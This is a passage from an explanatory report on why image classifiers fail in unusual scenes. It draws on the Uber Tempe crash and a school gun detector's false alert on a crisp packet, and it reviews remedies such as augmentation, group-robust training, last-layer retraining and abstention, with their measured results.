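On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this timeline:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
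|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

These labels came from radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, so the case is not direct evidence about programs that label photographs.

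The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane.

This mattered because the car had detected her early enough to stop. A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures for speed and permitted braking gives a stopping distance of about 42 metres, which the car covered in 2.1 seconds. Ignoring any software delay, the car could have stopped in time if it had made a correct prediction within 3.5 seconds of first detecting her.

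The NTSB attributes both the missing label and the wrong predictions to where she was crossing. There was no crosswalk, and the system's design did not account for people who cross elsewhere. As with the sheep errors, an expectation about where things belong led to a wrong result, but here the expectation came at least partly from the system's design, not only from skewed training data. There is no comparison with the same woman at a crosswalk, so the bicycle beside her may also have helped make the labels unstable.

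The labelling fault was one of several causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator's failure to watch the road. She had been looking down towards her phone for five of the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross there, possibly while impaired by drugs.

When the car's software detected the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second, as Uber had programmed it to do out of concern about false alarms. The software was also not designed to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision. Uber had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic emergency braking.

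Uber later changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changed. This makes a wrong label less dangerous but no less likely. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Omnilert, a weapon detector that analyses footage from the school system's cameras, had flagged him as possibly holding a gun when he was holding a packet of Doritos.

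According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), the program sent the mistaken alert at 7:04 pm and safety staff cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal, who school officials said did not know about the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer. The officer called the local precinct, and the first police arrived at 7:23.

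Explanations for the program's mistake differ. Omnilert's spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the lighting, the packet's colouring and the way Allen held it caused the error. He said that the image still looked like a gun to most people, but the company would not release it. Allen, who had seen the image, said that it looked like a bag of chips. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found* reports that Maryland's inspector general for education attributed the alert to the position and angle of Allen's hand, and said that the packet itself was not the perceived threat.

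None of these explanations involves the school grounds or any other unusual setting. The inspector general's account is compatible with a context effect, because the hand is context in the broad sense of everything other than the object. But establishing that effect would require a test, such as showing the detector the same packet in different hand positions, and nobody has published one.

The program's mistake may not have been obvious. In a lawsuit filed in November 2026, the students allege that the alert had a confidence of 90% and that Omnilert's own reviewers approved the image before forwarding it (IBTimes UK, *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*). No court has ruled on their claims.

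A detector that searches for something very rare can also be expected to raise frequent false alarms. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*, the students' lawyer says there are 12 a day in the county. Accounts put the number of cameras at 7,000 to 9,500, so that is about one false alarm per camera every two years. Omnilert says it deliberately sends anything that could be a firearm for review, because missing a real gun would be worse.

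The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the county's alerts had required the police. The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* reports this as 99% of alerts being false positives. But an alert that didn't require the police isn't necessarily a false positive, since it might correctly show a school officer's gun, for example.

### What incident reports leave out

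Newspapers report when a detector misidentifies a crisp packet and armed police respond, but not the thousands of packets that a detector correctly ignores. One incident is a single error, so it cannot show whether unusual settings cause more errors. That would require counts of errors and correct results in both usual and unusual settings.

Official records seldom include labelling errors that caused no harm. By March 2018, Uber's test cars had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 other crashes and incidents involving the company's cars in self-driving mode over the previous year and a half, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. These figures count collisions rather than labels, so they can't show how often the software harmlessly mislabelled someone crossing away from a crosswalk.

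Companies seldom publish error rates by setting, and the available figures may come from public hearings. CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools* reports what officials told a committee in Baltimore about a different product, Evolv's walk-through scanners, which don't classify photographs. About 30% of 14,000 daily entries set off an alert, nearly all because of things like laptops and drink cans. Even these figures don't show where or when the alerts were most common.

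Missed objects are even harder to interpret. According to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*, Omnilert did not detect a gun before a fatal school shooting in Nashville in January 2025. But the gun was hidden from the cameras, so the program could not have recognised it.

All of these errors were accidental, but people can deliberately make themselves or their belongings look unusual to avoid detection. Error rates measured on ordinary footage may then be far too low, because they do not account for people looking for a system's weaknesses.

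## Trials of remedies as tests of the cause

If researchers change one thing about how a classifier learns and its errors in unusual scenes disappear, that thing was probably part of the cause. But the remedy may have changed more than its designers intended, or made up for a fault without removing it. The most informative comparisons are therefore between a remedy and a slightly weaker version of it.

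### Pasting in unlikely companions

Data augmentation makes extra training pictures by altering existing ones. Copy-and-paste augmentation cuts objects out of some pictures and pastes them, with their labels, into others. If a classifier relies on the objects usually found near a toaster because it has rarely seen a toaster without them, pasting toasters next to giraffes should reduce that reliance.

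Gairola and colleagues wrote a sampling rule that favours such pairs. For each training picture, a program finds the kind of object that is largest in it, $a$, and chooses another kind, $j$, to paste in with probability

$$P(j\mid a)\propto e^{\beta A(a,j)},\qquad A(a,j)=\frac{1-\text{NPMI}(a,j)}{2}$$

The atypicality $A$ is 0 for two things that appear only together and 1 for two that never do. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the rule favours odd pairs. At zero, every kind of object is equally likely, and the researchers used 3.5. Here is the calculation for a toaster with three possible companions and invented NPMI values:

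| Object to paste | NPMI with toaster | Atypicality | $e^{3.5A}$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 6% |
| Car | −0.2 | 0.6 | 8.2 | 19% |
| Giraffe | never together | 1 | 33.1 | 75% |

The rule came in only late in training. The researchers took a network partway through training with ordinary pasting and finished its training with the rule and 7,805 generated scenes of odd combinations. They then averaged its weights with those of a network that had used ordinary pasting throughout. These are the F1 scores for the fine-tuned DINOv3 classifier:

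| Training | All COCO test photographs | Typical minus atypical, real photographs | Generated scenes of never-seen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.9 | 5.5 | 62.6 |
| Pasting real objects | 81.6 | 3.7 | 86.5 |
| Pasting real and generated objects | 82.1 | 4.1 | 95.0 |
| The same, with the new rule | 82.5 | 3.9 | 96.1 |

The rise from 62.6 to 96.1 is strong evidence that the training pictures caused most of the errors on these scenes. It is much weaker evidence for the new rule, because ordinary pasting had already reached 95.0. Ordinary pasting chooses objects without regard to what is already in the picture, so it also puts some toasters next to giraffes, although Gairola and colleagues argue that it preserves the usual co-occurrences. The new rule and its extra scenes added 1.0 point on never-seen pairs and narrowed the gap on real photographs by 0.1, averaged over four training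 runs of each kind.

The same image generator produced the test scenes and the generated training scenes, so the classifier may have benefited from training on the generator's style. To check, the researchers scored only test scenes whose objects never appeared in the generated training scenes. The full method still scored 95.9 on never-seen pairs, compared with 62.8 for standard training. Pasting real objects alone, without a generator, produced 24 of the 33.5 points gained in the main test.

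On real photographs the gap shrank by only 1.6 points. On photographs from Objects365, a separate collection, it shrank by even less, from 7.9 to 7.7. Some of the remaining gap may come from object size or clutter rather than companions, since the real photographs were not matched for either. The generated scenes may also suit this method unusually well, because they were made from captions describing simple scenes with every object fully visible, whereas objects in real photographs often hide one another.

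A smaller gap can also result from worse performance. Mosaic, an augmentation that tiles four photographs into one, lowered the Co-DINO detector's score by 7.1 points on typical photographs and by 4.3 on atypical ones, which narrowed the gap between them from 9.2 to 6.4 points.

The researchers also tried removing companion objects. In training photographs with two kinds of object, a program erased one kind and filled in the background. This lowered DINOv3's score on pairs it had never seen from 67.2 to 65.8 and widened the gap on real photographs from 4.8 to 5.2 points. Deleting companions did not help as varying them had, because a toaster alone is still unlike a toaster beside a giraffe. The theory of new combinations also predicts that variety in training is what helps.

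### Waterbirds and the worst group

Pasting changes the pictures. Other remedies keep the pictures and change how the network learns from them. The usual test for these is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built by pasting photographed birds onto land or water backgrounds. The classifier has to say whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In training, the background matches the bird 95% of the time, which leaves two small groups of exceptions:

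| Group | Training pictures | Average penalty (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 0.02 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 0.50 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 0.05 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.00 |

Ordinary training minimises the average penalty over all 4,795 pictures. With the invented penalties, that average is only 0.056, although the network does badly on waterbirds on land. Group-robust training instead minimises the highest of the four group averages, which here is 1.00. It does this by keeping a weight for each group and raising the weights of the groups with the largest penalties during training.

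Researchers judge the result by worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy in any of the four groups. Sagawa and colleagues obtained these results with a ResNet-50 that had already learned from ImageNet:

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Drawing equally from all four groups | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group-robust | 93.5% | 91.4% |

All three networks were trained on the same 56 photographs of waterbirds on land, so the low score after ordinary training can't be due only to a shortage of such photographs. The way training added up the errors also mattered.

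The group-robust objective was not enough on its own. With the usual settings, the networks fitted almost every training picture, including the exceptions, so the loss was close to zero for every group and there was no worst group left to improve. On portraits of blond and dark-haired celebrities, ordinary and group-robust training with these settings both scored 41.1% on the worst group. A strong penalty on large weights, which makes memorising harder, raised the group-robust score to 86.7%.

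On Waterbirds, the same kind of penalty lowered ordinary training's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%. The network could no longer memorise the rare pictures, and learning to classify them another way would have reduced the average loss only slightly. Preventing memorisation therefore helped only when the training objective also gave the rare pictures more weight.

The choice of pictures within each group also matters. *Mind the Tail* (2026) tested ways of choosing a smaller training set from Waterbirds. Random selection gave a worst-group accuracy of 52.3%, and selecting more exceptions raised it to 63.7%. With the same number from each group, choosing easy pictures gave 64.0%, but choosing difficult ones gave 52.2%. Selecting pictures for the variety of their visual patterns did better than any of these.

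### Retraining only the last layer

These results don't show whether an ordinarily trained network has failed to learn the features of birds or has learned them but gives them too little weight. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, distinguished between these possibilities. They trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small set with equal numbers of images from the four groups, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

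With the new layer, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The layer could only change how much each existing feature counted, so the features must already have contained enough information to tell the birds apart. The same repair works on the toy classifier from the beginning of this report. When the lamb is in someone's arms, setting the weights for green ground and human arms to zero raises the share for "sheep" from 25% to 67% without changing the features.

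A second experiment needed no retraining. Kirichenko and colleagues tested ordinarily trained networks on birds against plain grey, where no background could mislead them:

| Training pictures whose background matched the bird | Worst group, land and water backgrounds | Worst group, plain grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94% |

Even the network trained without any exceptions could recognise the birds against a neutral background. But it was pretrained on ImageNet, so some of its bird features may have come from there.

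The researchers also trained networks from scratch on pictures with an easy handwritten digit in the top half and something harder in the bottom half. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a network with a new last layer could still classify the harder half well. It failed when the digit always matched and the harder half showed a car or a truck. This fits the theory that a network may never learn the object properly if a much simpler shortcut has no exceptions.

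Other tests show faults in layers before the last. When a picture's outline and texture suggested different objects, a standard ResNet-50 went by the outline 21.4% of the time. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on such pictures raised it to 81.4%. Gairola and colleagues likewise found that pasting real and generated objects raised DINOv3's score on unseen pairs to 67.9 when they trained only the last layer and to 95.0 when they trained the whole network.

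Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried last-layer retraining on medical images. They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst-performing group but leaves the classifier susceptible to misleading features. Waterbirds may therefore be an easy case, because it has only two labels and the network already had good features for birds.

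### The same test on newer image models

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested CLIP and the newer SigLIP 2 on Waterbirds. Without any training on the task, worst-group accuracy was 51.3% for CLIP and 50.9% for SigLIP 2. Retraining the last layer on balanced pictures raised it to 91.3% and 92.2%, much as it had for the older ResNet. These models therefore also had useful features that their usual way of choosing a label did not use.

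Last-layer retraining needs some training images that break the usual pairing of object and background. When every waterbird in training is on water and every landbird on land, an ordinary new last layer scored only 24.5% with CLIP and 21.9% with SigLIP 2. For this case, Zaazou and Thomas trained the rest of the network in advance. They pasted each cut-out object onto many random backgrounds and averaged the model's features across these images. Because the backgrounds differ, the average mostly keeps the features of the object. They then trained the model to produce that average whatever the background.

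With this preparation, worst-group accuracy was 91.8% for CLIP and 92.7% for SigLIP 2, even though the later training contained no exceptions. Comparison models trained on the same pasted pictures, but to name the birds in the ordinary way, scored 71.4% and 76.8% respectively. Seeing the varied pictures therefore accounts for much of the gain, and the instruction to ignore the background accounts for the rest. The preparation used the same collections of birds and backgrounds as Waterbirds, which probably made the test easier. On real photographs from CounterAnimal, the prepared models still outperformed the originals by more than 10 points in both tests, each comparing two similar kinds of bird.

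This remedy works only when a program can separate the misleading feature from the object. It could help a classifier recognise a lamb in a kitchen, but not an orange sheep, because the sheep keeps its colour when it is cut out of the image.

### Training a vision-language model on odd questions

Li and colleagues tried a small remedy on Qwen3-VL-8B, the best of the 18 vision-language models on their ORIC test. They fine-tuned it on 600 yes-or-no questions about unexpected objects that were present and plausible objects that were absent, using different pictures from those in the test.

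The model wrote eight answers to each question. Each answer earned one point if it was correct and another if it followed the required format. The procedure then made answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely. Suppose all eight follow the format but only two are correct, so two score 2 points and six score 1. Subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answers +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight score the same, every adjusted score is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

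| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ORIC, average F1 | 79.6 | 82.8 |
| ORIC, unexpected objects found | 74.6% | 75.9% |
| ORIC, absent objects correctly rejected | 84.7% | 89.8% |
| AMBER (objects, attributes and relations), F1 | 87.5 | 90.5 |
| HallusionBench (illusions and figures), F1 | 69.4 | 69.8 |

The model improved mostly at rejecting plausible objects that weren't there, which is the error on Shane's empty hillsides. It became only slightly better at finding objects that didn't fit the scene. It also improved on AMBER, so the training did more than teach it about ORIC's questions, but the training had almost no effect on illusions.

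Six hundred questions are probably too few to teach a large model to recognise new objects, so the training more likely changed how the model used what it could already detect, as with worked examples in the prompt. Asking the original model to reason step by step did not help, so the reasoning format alone doesn't explain the gain. But Li and colleagues compared the trained model with the original, not with one trained on 600 ordinary questions, so practice at answering yes or no could account for part of the improvement.

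### Larger models and more data

One remedy is scale, which developers pursue anyway. Larger models narrowed the gaps measured by Gairola and colleagues and by Wang, Lin and Chen. More data of the same kind did not close the gaps found by Gairola and colleagues or by Xiao and colleagues, and it did not help Fergus's wildlife classifier on volunteers' pictures.

A larger model can help considerably. With the same pretraining data and a new last layer, the smallest version of DINOv3 scored 19.0 on never-seen pairs and the largest scored 52.8. But even the largest missed much of what people name easily. On ORIC, GPT-5 did no better than Qwen3-VL-8B, though OpenAI doesn't publish GPT-5's size.

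A dataset ten times the size of Waterbirds, with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, would contain 560 waterbirds on land instead of 56, which would give a network more chances to learn the birds themselves. But a land background would still predict "landbird" just as strongly, so it would be just as useful to a network trained in the ordinary way. This may be why larger datasets raise overall accuracy without reliably closing the gap between usual and unusual scenes.

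Scores on the test with extra legs and stripes rose steeply, which shows that newer models can avoid many of these errors. Scale may not be the reason, because developers also changed the training data, the training methods and how long models reason.

### What the remedies cost

Ignoring context means losing useful evidence. Retraining the last layer lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds from 98.1% to 94.2%, measured on the same mix of groups as in training. Suppose a classifier is right about 99% of ordinary pictures and 75% of odd ones, and that retraining makes it right about 94% of both. If a share $s$ of the pictures are odd, the original classifier's accuracy in per cent is

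$$99-24s$$

This falls below 94 only when $s$ is more than about 0.21, so retraining would increase the total number of errors unless more than about a fifth of the pictures were odd. It could still be worthwhile if errors on the odd pictures were much more harmful than other errors, as when a car has to detect pedestrians.

Some remedies avoid this drawback. Pasting objects raised DINOv3's overall accuracy on COCO slightly. Zaazou and Thomas improved average accuracy on Waterbirds with the preparation they used, but they deliberately sacrificed the model's general ability to recognise backgrounds.

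Most remedies also require someone to identify the misleading feature in advance. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) sorts them by how much group labelling they need. Group-robust training needs a group label, such as "waterbird on land", for every training picture. Last-layer retraining needs such labels only for a small separate set, and a few methods need none. Just Train Twice, a compromise, trains a network, treats the pictures it misclassifies as likely exceptions, and trains again with more weight on them. In the comparison by Kirichenko and colleagues, it reached 86.7% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, but it still used group labels to choose its settings.

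A developer who balanced sheep pictures across fields and kitchens would not have balanced them for whether the sheep were on leashes, held in someone's arms or dyed orange. Each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of groups, so ten features would divide the sheep pictures into 1,024 groups, most of them empty. COCO has only 80 kinds of object, but these form 3,160 pairs and 82,160 sets of three, and 491 of the pairs never occur together in its training photographs.

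A model can improve without seeing pictures of every combination of object and background. Zaazou and Thomas prepared CLIP without using trucks, yet its worst-group accuracy at telling cars from trucks still rose by 30 points. On Waterbirds, their results with only 50 cut-out birds on enough different backgrounds were within 3% of those with about 5,000. A model that learns to ignore backgrounds for some objects can therefore also ignore them for related objects, but none of these tests shows that the benefit extends to strange colours or extra legs.

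### Declining to answer

A system could also abstain when it is unsure and pass the picture to a person. Whether this pays depends on how much a wrong answer costs. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ and an abstention scores 0, a system that is right with probability $p$ should answer only when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of $c=3$ for wrong answers, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. With no penalty, it should always guess. Li and colleagues cite this incentive as a reason models guess from the scene, but their training gave no credit for "not sure", so it could not have taught the model to abstain.

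Abstaining also works only if the classifier has low confidence when it is wrong. With a confidence threshold of 75%, the toy classifier would withhold two wrong labels, "dog" for the held lamb (69%) and "flower" for the orange sheep (60%). It would still report a sheep on the empty hillside (86%), because a classifier that has learned to rely on the background can be most confident when the background is most misleading.

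Azure's caption for the painting of Jesus, which mentioned a telephone, had a confidence close to the average for good captions in Microsoft's earlier test. A threshold high enough to stop it might also have stopped many good captions. SpeciesNet partly abstains when it gives a broad label such as "animal", which is safer than a wrong species but less useful to someone counting deer.

Neither ORIC nor the Waterbirds experiments let models abstain. A proper test would measure how many unusual pictures a system declines to label, how many of its remaining answers are wrong, and how many ordinary pictures it declines unnecessarily.
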